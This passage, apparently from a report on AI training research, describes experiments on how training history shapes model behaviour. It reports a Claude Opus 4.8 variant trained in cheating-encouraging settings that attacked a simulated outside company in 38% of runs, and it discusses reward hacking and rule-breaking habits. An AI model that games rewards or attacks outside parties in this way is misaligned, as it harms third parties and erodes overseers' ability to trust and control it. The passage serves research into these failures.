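Anthropic has some direct evidence that training history matters. Its researchers trained a second version of Mythos 5 from the same midpoint, adding more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded only stopping. This version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released one. They also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged cheating. It attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none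 of the eight released models they tested did. Training therefore changed the behaviour, but that result would fit either a desire for reward or a collection of rule-breaking habits. The offer in the table could help distinguish the two, provided it concerns a kind of task on which this version never learned to cheat.
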